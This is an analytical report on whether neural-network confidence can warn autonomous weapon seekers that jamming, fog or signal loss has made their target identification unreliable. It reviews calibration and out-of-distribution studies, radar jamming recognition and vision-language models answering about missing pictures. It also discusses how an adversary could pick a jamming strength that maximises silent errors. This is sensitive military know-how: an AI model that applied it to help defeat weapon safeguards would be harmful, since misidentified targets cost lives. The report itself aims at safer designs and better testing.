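| Carry on | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Abort 90% of sorties regardless | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Abort on a warning that stops 90% of wrong attacks and 50% of right ones | 25 | 2 | 0.08 | 4 |

Aborting regardless of the target reduces wrong hits only because it reduces all hits. A commander who still needs 50 right hits has to fly 1,000 sorties instead of 100, and they produce the same 20 wrong hits. In this case the supporters of carrying on are right, since the rule makes each success ten times as expensive without making it any cleaner. The warning in the last row produces one-fifth as many wrong hits for each right one and only doubles the number of sorties. In general,

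new ratio = old ratio × (share of wrong attacks that continue ÷ share of right attacks that continue)

The rule therefore improves the ratio only if warnings stop a larger share of wrong attacks than of right ones. Even a large improvement may not make flying worthwhile. If a wrong hit does 19 times as much harm as a right hit does good, the value of 100 sorties is 50 − 20 × 19 = −330 when the weapon carries on despite warnings. Stopping on a warning raises this to 25 − 2 × 19 = −13, which is still worse than not flying. To break even while stopping half of the right attacks, the warnings would have to stop about 93.4% of the wrong ones.

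Counting sorties overstates the losses from stopping if the weapon can fly again. In the last row, the warning stops 25 right attacks and 18 wrong ones. If all 43 drones return safely, the force loses 57 drones for 25 right hits, or 2.3 per hit, compared with 2 if the drones always carry on. A missile that aborts is lost, so stopping doubles the number of missiles lost per right hit, from 2 to 4. Stopping is therefore much easier to justify for a reusable drone, provided that it can navigate back.

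### The pressure to lower the threshold

Commanders may change the threshold during a war, however carefully it was calculated beforehand. Scaleout advertises that armed forces can configure how its software ranks targets and use it at different levels of autonomy, depending on the mission and the rules of engagement. If the engagement threshold is just as easy to change, a commander who needs more hits could lower it.

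Suppose a drone force encounters 100 possible targets. The network's confidence is above 95% for 40 of them, and it identifies 97% of these correctly. For another 40, its confidence is between 80% and 95%, and it identifies 88% correctly. If the force attacks only targets above 95% confidence and every attack hits, it makes 38.8 right hits and 1.2 wrong ones on average. Lowering the threshold to 80% gives 74 right hits and 6 wrong ones. The commander sees almost twice as many right hits, but there are also five times as many wrong ones. If a wrong hit does 19 times as much harm as a right hit does good, the expected value falls from +16 to −40, measured in right hits.

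The benefits of a lower threshold are also easier to see than the harm. Everyone involved notices an aborted attack at once, especially soldiers who were relying on it, but a wrong hit behind enemy lines may never be discovered. Outsiders can take a long time to learn even of an autonomous weapon's successes. According to Small Wars Journal, the manufacturer confirmed the deaths near Bakhmut about two years after the test.

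Fear of attack also makes crews more likely to fire. In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. The British inquiry listed the system's broad criteria for recognising such missiles among the contributing factors. Broad criteria reduce the chance of missing a real missile but increase the chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for one.

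A lower threshold can be justified when holding fire has become more dangerous, because G has increased. But a commander may lower it without estimating how many more wrong hits will follow, or keep the lower threshold after the emergency has passed. One safeguard is to have someone who is not responsible for the mission's success approve any change.

Another option is to keep records. Amoroso and colleagues support a "glass box" proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on such weapons. Each weapon would automatically store evidence that operators had exercised the required control over an attack. A treaty organisation could request this evidence if it had good reason to suspect illegal autonomous use. If the record also included the sensor's alarms and the threshold in force, investigators could check whether a weapon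 had attacked despite a warning and who had allowed it.

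## Does confidence fall when the signal is lost?

When a sensor loses its signal, a model's confidence can serve as a warning in two ways. Average confidence can fall, which would show that conditions have deteriorated. Confidence can also remain higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so that rejecting low-confidence answers removes mainly errors. A model can have one of these properties without the other, and many experiments measure only one.

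Suppose a classifier with a jammed sensor gets 40 of 100 frames right. If it reports 96% confidence for each right answer and 94% for each wrong one, its average confidence is 94.8%, far above its accuracy, but a threshold of 95% would remove every error. If it reports 40% for every frame, its average confidence matches its accuracy and is low enough to indicate a problem, but no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

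Researchers measure ranking by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence. Ties count as half. This ranking score, called AUROC, is 100% in the first example and 50%, the level of chance, in the second.

The ranking score also depends on which frames are included. Suppose a model's confidence is 99% on 500 clear frames, where it gets 495 right, and 80% on 500 empty frames, where it gets 125 right by guessing. Within each group, every answer has the same confidence, so the ranking score is 50%. Over all 1,000 frames it is 89%, because most right answers come from clear frames and most errors from empty ones. A threshold of 90% would reject all the empty frames.

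When the signal is lost completely, an answer can be right only by luck. Within those frames, confidence scores will rank a right answer above a wrong one only about 50% of the time, so only a fall in average confidence can indicate the loss. When part of the signal survives, ranking is more useful because some answers are still worth acting on.

### A car radar in a new scene

Patel and colleagues tested the confidence of small neural networks on radar data in 2021. They repeatedly drove a test car with a radar on its front bumper through a scene with seven kinds of object: a car, a construction barrier, a motorbike, a baby carriage, a bicycle, a pedestrian and a stop sign. They trained ten networks to name the objects, each from about 192,000 samples at distances of up to 30 m. They then tested the networks on a further drive through the same scene and on a second scene with another layout,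 other driving patterns and some different objects, such as another model of car, and averaged the results.

| | Same scene | New scene |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.7% | 59.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.117 | 0.307 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration error after correction | 0.019 | 0.134 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers after correction | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The networks were heavily overconfident in both scenes, so the calibration error is roughly average confidence minus accuracy. Adding that error to accuracy gives an average confidence of about 93% in the familiar scene and 90% in the new one. Accuracy fell by 22 percentage points between the two scenes, while average confidence fell by only about three.

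On the same assumption, right answers in the new scene had an average confidence of about 94%, compared with 85% for wrong ones. Right answers therefore probably still tended to rank above wrong ones by confidence, although Patel and colleagues did not report a ranking score.

The correction in the table adjusts the output probabilities of a trained network and was the best overall of the three methods tested. It was tuned on 2,446 samples from the first scene and worked much better there than in the new scene, where the remaining calibration error was seven times as large. The correction therefore reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. A second method took about 2% of the computing time and did almost as well in the new scene, with a calibration error of 0.155 and a mean confidence of 0.66 on wrong answers.

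The researchers then damaged the radar data artificially at three strengths. Average accuracy fell from 76% to 51% to 37%, while confidence stayed high and the calibration error grew. Random guessing among seven classes would give 14%, so even the strongest damage left some usable signal. The networks also classified objects that belonged to none of the seven classes, including sandbags and concrete blocks, with very high confidence.

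This is good evidence that a radar classifier's average confidence does not always follow its accuracy. It is weaker evidence about jamming, because the researchers chose disturbances that a car radar might plausibly meet and acknowledge that their versions do not simulate real ones accurately. All the objects stood still, and the network had only three convolutional layers, so a larger one may behave differently.

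### Five models in fog measured in metres

Most robustness tests grade damage on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives an engineer no idea of how far a camera could see. In October 2026, Fauzan and Surya used simulated fog with a known visibility instead. For each point in a photograph, they calculated

brightness = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−3.912 × distance ÷ visibility)

where J is the brightness without fog, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the original light that gets through. The number 3.912 comes from the definition of visibility as the distance at which a black object's contrast falls to 2%. An object 10 m away keeps 53% of its contrast at a visibility of 62.5 m, 8% at 15.6 m and 0.7% at 7.8 m. In an ordinary digital picture with 256 brightness steps, 0.7% leaves a difference of about one step between black and white.

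Researchers added fog to 1,000 photographs of outdoor scenes at eight levels, with visibility from 250 m down to 1.95 m. Five small open models then chose from four names for an object in a red box. The researchers drew the box after adding the fog so it stayed visible. A model's internal confidence was the highest probability it assigned to any of the four options. The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence and, in a separate run, let them decline to answer if the image was too unclear. The results for Qwen3-VL-2B are typical of three of the other models.

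| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Abstention when offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% |

Accuracy fell halfway to chance in all five models at visibilities of 12 to 16 m. At 1.95 m, all five answered at about the level of chance, but four still had a mean internal confidence of 68% to 84% and stated confidence of 61% to 100%. The internal confidence of these four never fell halfway to chance, even in the thickest fog. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy reached the halfway point at 12.1 m, but its confidence still had not done so at 1.95 m, when visibility was 6.2 times lower.

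Ranking lasted longer than calibration but eventually failed too. Qwen3-VL-2B's ranking score was 98% at 62.5 m, 89% at 15.6 m and 53% at 1.95 m, and two other models' scores fell in nearly the same way. At 15.6 m, when about a quarter of the answers were wrong, a threshold on internal confidence would still have removed many more errors than right answers, but at 1.95 m it would have removed both equally.

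Discarding answers below a high confidence threshold did not make the rest reliable. Fauzan and Surya pooled the results for visibilities of 15.6 m and below with those from a simulated underwater test. About half of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers had an internal confidence of at least 90%, but only 45% of those were right. For two other models, 46% and 50% of the answers that met this threshold were right.

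Average confidence fell from 100% to 81% for this model, and a designer who knew both numbers could use the drop as an alarm. The drop would be easy to detect over a series of different pictures. However, a seeker sees the same target in frame after frame, so its confidence might settle at one unusually high or low value, and averaging more frames would not help much.

The fifth model, SmolVLM2, behaved differently. Its internal confidence fell from 70% on clear pictures to 38% in the thickest fog, roughly tracking its accuracy, which fell from 85% to 25%. It was the least accurate model on clear pictures and was underconfident on them, but its average confidence would have given the best warning of the five.

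### When the model may decline

Letting the models decline to answer worked much better than relying on their confidence. As visibility fell, the four confident models' abstention rate reached its halfway point slightly before their accuracy did, at a visibility 1.15 to 1.6 times as high. At a visibility of 7.8 m, these models declined 85% to 97% of the questions.

With this early warning, Qwen3-VL-4B also declined many questions it could answer. At 15.6 m, it declined 64% of the questions but identified 74% of the objects when it had to choose, so it declined at least 38% of the questions despite being able to answer them. This could be a serious problem for a weapon that loses its chance to attack whenever it declines, but may be acceptable for one that can take another look.

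The wording of the option to decline mattered in fog, as it had with blank pictures. With "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B declined only 53% of the questions at 7.8 m and 64% in the thickest fog. Rewording the request for a stated confidence did not replace the option to decline. In one version, Fauzan and Surya told the models to give a low number if the picture was too unclear. Qwen3-VL-2B's average stated confidence in the thickest fog was then 96%, compared with 90% without the instruction.

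Yes-or-no questions were the worst case. In the thickest fog, the four models answered "no" almost every time, as they did with blank pictures, with internal confidence of 92% to 100%. Their accuracy was exactly 50% because "no" was the right answer to half of the questions.

### What a blank picture reveals

High confidence in thick fog could come from a faint trace of the object still in the image. To test this, Fauzan and Surya replaced each photograph with uniform grey, leaving only the red box. Accuracy was 24% to 30%, close to chance.

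| Model | Internal confidence at 1.95 m | Internal confidence on blank picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 81% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84% | 84% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 68% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 79% | 80% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 38% | 38% |

The two columns are almost identical, so the confidence that remained in thick fog must have come from something the blank pictures also contained, such as the question, the options, the box or the uniform picture itself. Each model has its own level of confidence without evidence. An engineer could easily measure it before trusting any threshold, since a threshold below that level will accept most answers from a sensor that has lost its signal.

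The researchers' method of calculating internal confidence may have raised these levels. They rescaled the probabilities of the four options to add up to 100% and ignored the probability of any other response. If a model gave the options 8%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, and gave the remaining 90% to other responses, its calculated confidence would be 80%.

The standard fog test would not have revealed the problem. Fauzan and Surya matched its five severity levels to their own fog by comparing how much contrast was left, and found median visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m. All five levels are milder than the range in which the models failed, and accuracy stayed within five percentage points of its value on clear pictures. The match is approximate because the researchers had to replace the contrast measure they had chosen in advance, which did not work, and because the visibility equivalent to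 each level varied widely between pictures.

The fog was simplified to have the same density everywhere. A network estimated the distances from single photographs, so all the visibilities could be wrong by the same factor, although this would not change the ratios between them. One model was given only 400 of the photographs and another only 600. The models were not compared with people, who might fail at the same visibility.

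### Stated and internal confidence in the dark

The July 2026 study by Ferdous covers more kinds of damage but far fewer pictures. Two small models identified dishes in 100 original photographs and in versions with six kinds of damage, each at three strengths, which gave 3,800 answers. Internal confidence was the mean probability of the words in the answer.

Only darkness made accuracy collapse. At the strongest level, the pictures had 15% of their original brightness and added noise. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 percentage points and its internal confidence by 6. The accuracy of the second model, SmolVLM, fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal confidence also barely changed.

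Qwen2-VL-2B's internal confidence ranked its answers well until the strongest level of darkness, where its ranking score was 62%, compared with 92% at the middle level. With 100 pictures per level, the 62% score could plausibly lie anywhere between 48% and 75%, so it may be no better than chance. SmolVLM's score was 54%. Both models' confidence therefore stopped ranking their answers well under the same conditions as it did for the models in thick fog.

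The evidence that confidence ranks answers well under mild damage is weaker than it looks. Ferdous considers internal confidence's advantage over stated confidence statistically robust in four conditions, including the original pictures. But in at least three of them, the model was 99% accurate, so each ranking score depends on a single wrong answer. Strong glare gives better evidence because it caused 13 errors. The ranking score under glare was 91% for internal confidence and 69% for stated confidence, though the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

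SmolVLM rarely stated its confidence. In a trial with three ways of asking, it gave a usable number in only one of five attempts and otherwise just named the dish. A system that relies on stated confidence therefore needs a rule for when the number is missing.

### Answers that do not depend on the target

A laser spot or a patch of smoke can hide the target and leave the rest of the picture intact. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, from September 2026, comes closest to this case. Its author, Zhang, used software to find the part of a picture that a question was about, blurred it and measured how much the model's output changed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

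change = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability of each possible next word with the sharp picture, and q is its probability with the blurred one. Zhang counted a change below 0.05 as insensitivity. With two possible answers, a drop in confidence from 97% to 90% gives 0.04, which is below that threshold, and a drop from 97% to 85% gives 0.08.

Between 40% and 97% of the outputs were insensitive, depending on the model and the set of questions. The study covered six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest did no better than a smaller version of the same model. When Zhang blurred the whole picture instead, only 6% of one model's outputs were insensitive, compared with 42% for the local blur.

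Damage to the whole picture usually changes the output, but it does not always lower the confidence. A change from "tank, 97%" to "truck, 97%" gives no warning. When only the target disappears, both the answer and its confidence may stay the same.

The models' image encoders, which turn a picture into features, preserved information about the local blur. Zhang selected 83 cases in which one model's output was insensitive to the blur and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features. These classifiers told blurred pictures from sharp ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same cases, the models' most likely answer changed only 2% to 11% of the time. For the model used to select the cases, the low rate is partly a result of that selection, but the other five models had similarly low rates.

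An unchanged answer can be reasonable, since a model may recognise a boat from the water around it, as people do. On one set of questions, the least sensitive fifth of one model's answers had an error rate of 10.5%, while the most sensitive fifth had no errors. On another set, the least sensitive fifth had the lower error rate, at 15% compared with 25%. A designer would therefore have to test whether insensitivity predicts errors on the weapon's own data.

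The study also measured how well ordinary confidence ranked answers about undamaged pictures. On questions about whether an object was present, the ranking score was 85% for one model and 54% for another, although both were right 88% of the time. High accuracy on undamaged pictures therefore does not guarantee that a model's confidence can rank its answers.

### Pictures that never arrived

*MIRAGE* (March 2026) tested a complete loss of signal by sending leading models of 2025 questions about a picture without the picture. The researchers wrote 200 questions that make sense only with a picture, ten in each of 20 subject areas. One asks for the number on a licence plate. GPT-5 checked whether each response mentioned the missing picture or expressed any doubt.

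Every model described missing pictures without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. A University of Virginia course page on the paper gives the rate as 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. The details were specific but inconsistent. When asked to identify a celestial object, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon, and each described features it had supposedly seen. One model reported exactly 98 people in a crowd.

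The same models flagged missing pictures more often on the companies' chat websites than through the programming interfaces. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to a question lowered the rate on the websites to about the same level as through the interfaces. An automated system that adds such a line to every request would keep adding it after a camera failed.

The experiment did not measure numerical confidence, so it cannot show whether average confidence fell or whether confidence still ranked some answers above others. It shows only that the answers usually contained no warning in their wording. A missing picture is easier to handle than a jammed one, since ordinary software can check whether a file has arrived before the model answers.

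### Later models and a better question

Miah and colleagues ran a related test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. This time every question came with a picture. A quarter of the pictures were the right ones, a quarter were black, a quarter were wrong but from the same subject area, and a quarter were from a different area. The published rates are unsupported answers as a share of all questions, so they cannot exceed 75%. Multiplying them by 4/3 gives the share of unusable pictures that the models accepted.

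| Model | Ordinary question | Model first classifies the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| Gemma3-4B | 99% | 81% |

For the last column, the researchers asked each model to answer the question and to classify the picture as relevant, unrelated or blank. The large improvement in the first three models agrees with the fog experiment, in which an option that named the problem worked better than a request for confidence. The small Gemma model improved much less, which is a concern for drones that can carry only a small computer.

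The first column probably overstates the problem, because the judge was given only the text and checked it for expressions of doubt. A model that accurately described a wrong picture could therefore be counted as failing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compared this kind of judge with one that also received a description of the picture. The measured failure rate of unmodified models was 70% to 98% with the text-only judge and 45% to 88% with the other. Comparison with human judgments suggested that even the second range was too high.

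In that paper, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsupported answers on 74% of black pictures, 38% of wrong pictures from the same subject area and 24% of wrong pictures from another area. The rate was highest for black pictures, even though they are the easiest to detect with a simple brightness measurement. The overall rate fell with model size, from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 39% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion.

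Training on blank and wrong pictures, which nearly eliminated answers to black pictures, can also make a model abstain more often as a picture gradually loses detail. One version trained this way had the drawback of abstaining on 22% of valid pictures even when they were sharp, and that rate rose to 75% as researchers blurred them.

Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between repeated answers, was poor at detecting a missing signal. In a test by Miah and colleagues, it was higher for an unrelated picture than for a relevant one in only 61% of random pairs.

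### From street scenes to a jammed seeker

These experiments show that average confidence can stay high after most or all of the signal is lost. This happened with a small radar classifier and with several families of models that answer questions about pictures, so it is not limited to one design. Engineers should therefore assume that a military network may do the same until tests on it show otherwise.

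The civilian results do not predict the size of the effect in a seeker's network. In the same fog and on the same question, the five small models ended with average confidences ranging from 38% to 84%. A seeker's network has its own classes, training data and preprocessing, so its average confidence could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

The type of damage also matters. Simulated fog gradually turns a picture uniform grey, which resembles the loss of contrast in a thermal camera. The blank-picture tests resemble a sensor that has stopped delivering data. Noise jamming adds its own texture, and a laser can saturate part of the detector, so either could raise or lower confidence in ways that fog does not. Patel and colleagues' corrupted radar data are closer to radio interference, but their radar observed stationary street objects within 30 m, while a missile's radar must recognise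 distant, moving targets.

The form of the output may matter even more. In the earlier studies, fog lowered the drone detectors' confidence and made them miss targets, but the models in the multiple-choice test stayed confident in fog. One likely reason is that a detector can treat part of an image as background, while a multiple-choice question without an option to decline forces the model to name an object. A seeker that first detects objects and then classifies them might lose most targets in fog but assign a confident label to any patch of noise that gets through the detection stage.

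The results also vary with model size, which makes them harder to generalise. Larger models answered fewer questions for which they had no evidence. In the thickest fog, the stated confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 95% to 61%, while that of the 2-billion-parameter version stayed at 90%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and even if there is one, a small drone may not have the power or computing capacity to run a larger model.

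The aircraft recognition test in *JointHRRP-Net* applied simulated jamming directly but included no confidence figures, so both questions about confidence remain unanswered. The same kind of test could answer them with little extra work. At 76% accuracy, 1,000 jammed profiles would give about 240 errors, enough to measure a ranking score of around 80% to within about three percentage points. The network could also be run on profiles with jamming but no aircraft to measure its confidence in that case.

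## Do warnings hold against unfamiliar or enemy-chosen interference?

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the interference, and a designer could have prepared for it. In a war, the enemy could choose a type of jamming that was missing from the warning's training data, or a familiar type at exactly the strength where the warning works worst.

### Calibration when the data change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of how well methods estimate uncertainty when test data differ from training data. They trained networks on undamaged pictures, then tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths, 80 conditions in all. The table shows calibration errors, in percentage points, for small colour photographs from ten classes. In a quarter of the conditions, the error was at least as large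 as the figure in the last column.

| Method | Median error | Error in the worst quarter, at least |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Dropout sampling | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Dropout sampling looks better on the median alone, but the ensemble held up much better in bad conditions. Five networks were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit. But even the ensemble's calibration got worse as the corruption increased.

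The ensemble also did best on inputs from unknown classes, though not well enough to rely on. In one test, networks trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria were given DNA from those classes and 60 others. The best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tried in May to make the correction itself respond to unfamiliar data. Their detectors find objects around a car in three dimensions, one with cameras and the other with a lidar. For each possible object, the detector computes a list of 256 features. A second network learns how common such features are among correct detections in the training data. When the features of a new detection are rare, the correction can lower its confidence further. In the version based on temperature scaling, the temperature for each detection is

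T × (1 + γ × tanh(s × d))

where T is the ordinary temperature and d measures how far the density of the features is from its usual value. The constant s sets how strongly the temperature reacts, and γ limits the change.

The researchers tested the detectors on ten kinds of corruption at three strengths. Calibration error here is the gap, in percentage points, between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that match a real object.

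| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Best ordinary method | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Best density-aware method | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Ordinary corrections, fitted separately for each class of object, brought most of the improvement. Accounting for density reduced the error under corruption by only another 0.2 to 0.3 points, leaving it more than twice as high as on clean data. Accounting for density helped more when the researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, cutting the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

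The limit γ prevents extreme corrections, but it also restricts how far a warning can lower the detector's confidence. If T is 1 and γ is 0.5, a detection with 97% confidence can fall no lower than 91%, however strange its features are. The calibration error doesn't count objects that the detector misses. The published figures also average over all 30 conditions, so a much worse result in one of them could go unnoticed.

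In this study, an ensemble of six camera detectors had a slightly higher calibration error on clean data than one uncorrected detector, and average precision fell from 38.3 to 33.2. In crowded streets, the software that combined their detections often merged neighbouring objects into one. Ensembles that work for classifying images therefore need a new test before anyone relies on them in a seeker, which also has to locate its target.

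### What a detector can learn without examples

A detector that recognises anything unfamiliar might avoid the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) examines when such detection is learnable, meaning that some algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible result with enough training data. The paper's results imply that there may be no single algorithm that achieves this in every situation, but it also identifies situations in which detection is learnable.

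Suppose the values of one feature are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in normal frames. One jammer produces values between 0.9 and 1, and another produces values between 0.4 and 0.5. A rule that rejects everything above 0.9 catches all frames from the first jammer and none from the second, and it rejects 10% of normal frames. Collecting more normal frames would not help the designer choose the right rule, because those frames are the same whichever jammer the enemy has.

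Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are less pessimistic. They note that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice, and they distinguish two standards for whether it can be learned. Uniform learnability requires one amount of training data to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the second standard. However, a designer who does not know what the enemy will send may also not know how much data is enough.

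Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common methods test for the wrong thing. A confidence threshold tests whether the network's choice among known labels is uncertain, and a distance score tests whether the input's features lie far from those of the training data, but neither tests whether the input came from a different source than the training data. When the researchers set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, methods based on class scores also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

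Distance scores can fail because training doesn't reward a network for learning features that it doesn't need to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance score ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar picture in only 54% of random pairings, because training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs.

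Estimating how common an input is does not solve the problem either, as one of their examples shows. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm that flags rare inputs would flag a value of −3, which is very rare among familiar inputs but about 3,000 times rarer among unfamiliar ones. The same alarm would pass a value of 1.5, although it is 2.7 times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones. The right decision depends on both curves, but the designer has data only for familiar inputs.

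Li and colleagues also tested adding an "unknown" class as a remedy. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. The network then assigned bottles and cans to the unknown class but not hamsters or mice. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about unfamiliar examples, cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points on pictures of known objects in an altered form.

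This criticism applies most directly to new kinds of object. Jamming changes the seeker's input but not the object, so a seeker that still identifies a tank correctly doesn't need to warn that the jamming is unfamiliar. A measure of uncertainty about the label may then be more useful than a test of whether the input is unfamiliar. But designers make networks insensitive to noise and other changes that don't affect the label, and Li and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to detect such changes from the network's output. Training a seeker to ignore jamming could therefore make it worse at warning about jamming.

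### Leaving a type of jamming out of training

Radar researchers have tested unfamiliar jamming, usually with networks that identify the jamming rather than the target. *Intelligent Radar Jamming Recognition in Open Set Environment* (2022) trained networks on eight simulated jamming types and added three new ones in the test. An ordinary network labelled all the new signals as known types. An entropy-based method flagged 80% of them as unknown, and OpenMax, a distance-based method, flagged 90%.

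Each of the new types in that study combined two types from the training data, so none was entirely new. Overall accuracy was about 60% when the jamming and the noise were equally strong, and reached about 90% only when the jamming was roughly six times as strong as the noise.

In *An Open-Set Recognition Method for Active Radar Jamming Signals*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated 11 types of jamming, always about three times as strong as the radar echo, and trained their network on only six. They also varied the noise, and the table gives the results at four ratios of echo to noise.

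| Echo relative to noise | Accuracy on known jamming | Unknown jamming flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 67% | 8% |
| −8 dB | 95% | 39% |
| 0 dB | 99.9% | 75% |
| 8 dB | 100% | 96% |

The paper defines accuracy over known and unknown signals together, but the accuracy figures are consistent only with results for the known ones. Four of the ten signal types in this comparison were unknown, and the network missed 61% of the unknown signals at −8 dB, so its overall accuracy at that level could not have exceeded 76%.

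At −8 dB, the network identified known jamming correctly 95% of the time but mistook most unknown jamming for a familiar type, a weakness that tests on known jamming alone would miss. Two rival methods flagged even less of the unknown jamming, 22% and 28%. Jamming at this level was hard to see, with only about half the power of the noise. The results suggest that a weak, unfamiliar jammer is the hardest to flag. They do not show how often such a jammer would make a seeker misidentify its target.

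Target recognition can get worse even when only the settings of a known jammer change. In *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify aircraft from radar echoes under 15 settings of one type of jamming, then tested them on six others. Their own network also receives a calculation of how the jamming would distort the echo of a single point. On simulated echoes from six military aircraft, its accuracy fell from 97% to 84% under the new settings, a more than fivefold increase in errors. The accuracy of five rival networks fell from 88–95% to 65–75%.

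On measured echoes from five types of airliner, the best network's accuracy fell from 97% to 89%. Sun and colleagues did not report confidence, so it is unclear how many of the additional errors a warning would have caught.

Results from satellite navigation suggest that a monitor's task affects how much accuracy it loses when interference changes. Heublein, Feigl and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ML Robustness in GNSS Interference Classification, Characterization & Localization*, recorded six types of interference in a large hall. When properties such as bandwidth differed between training and test signals, accuracy in naming the type fell only from 99.9% to 96.2%, but accuracy in judging the signal's power fell from 86% to 56%. A monitor could therefore name the jamming correctly but misjudge whether it is strong enough to matter. The researchers did not test performance on a type of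 interference left out of training.

Engineers can quickly add a new jammer to a system once someone has recorded it. Ott, Heublein and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Learning with Uncertainty-based Quadruplet Selection for Interference Classification in GNSS Data*, developed a method that learns new types of interference from a few examples and reached 97.7% accuracy on eight types recorded beside a motorway. Such updates come too late for the first mission to meet a new jammer, which still needs a general alarm for unfamiliar interference. *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026) describes one for radio signals that uses both features and class scores. On photographs, Li and colleagues found that combining the two did not consistently beat using either alone.

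### When the enemy chooses the strength

Even with a familiar jammer, an average over several strengths can hide the one that matters. The share of silent errors at each strength is

silent errors = share of wrong answers × (1 − share of wrong answers flagged)

The following figures are invented.

| Jamming | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
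| Medium | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Strong | 75% | 99% | 0.75% |

Strong jamming causes the most errors but the fewest silent ones, because the warning catches almost all of them. If the three strengths are equally common, the silent error rate averages 8.4%. An enemy who wants the weapon to make mistakes and can choose the jamming strength can raise that rate to 20%. Satellite navigation receivers are similarly vulnerable at intermediate jamming power.

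Under medium jamming, the weapon in this example acts on at most 60 right answers for every 20 wrong ones. When no alarm sounds, it is therefore right at most 75% of the time, far below the 95% engagement threshold in the earlier example.

A radar seeker can pass through the medium range of jamming even if the enemy doesn't choose it. Suppose the target carries a jammer with constant power. Each time the missile halves its distance to the target, the radar echo becomes 16 times as strong, because the radar signal travels both ways, but the jamming becomes only four times as strong. The ratio of jamming to echo therefore falls to a quarter. If "medium" covers a tenfold range of that ratio, it could last from a distance of 6.4 km to 2 km. At 250 m/s, the missile would spend about 18 seconds there.

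### What 300 clean trials prove

Random trials are a common way to test a warning. If the true rate of silent errors is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. After 300 trials without a silent error, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

That limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose medium jamming occurs in 1% of trials and causes silent errors in 20% of those, while the other trials have none. The overall rate is then 1% × 20% = 0.2%, and the weapon has a 55% chance of completing 300 trials without a silent error. If an enemy always uses medium jamming, the silent error rate is still 20%.

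The 300 trials would include only about three with medium jamming. Three trials without a failure are consistent with any failure rate up to 63% at the same level of confidence, so they provide almost no evidence about that condition. Adding more trials from the same mix is inefficient, because 99 of every 100 test other conditions.

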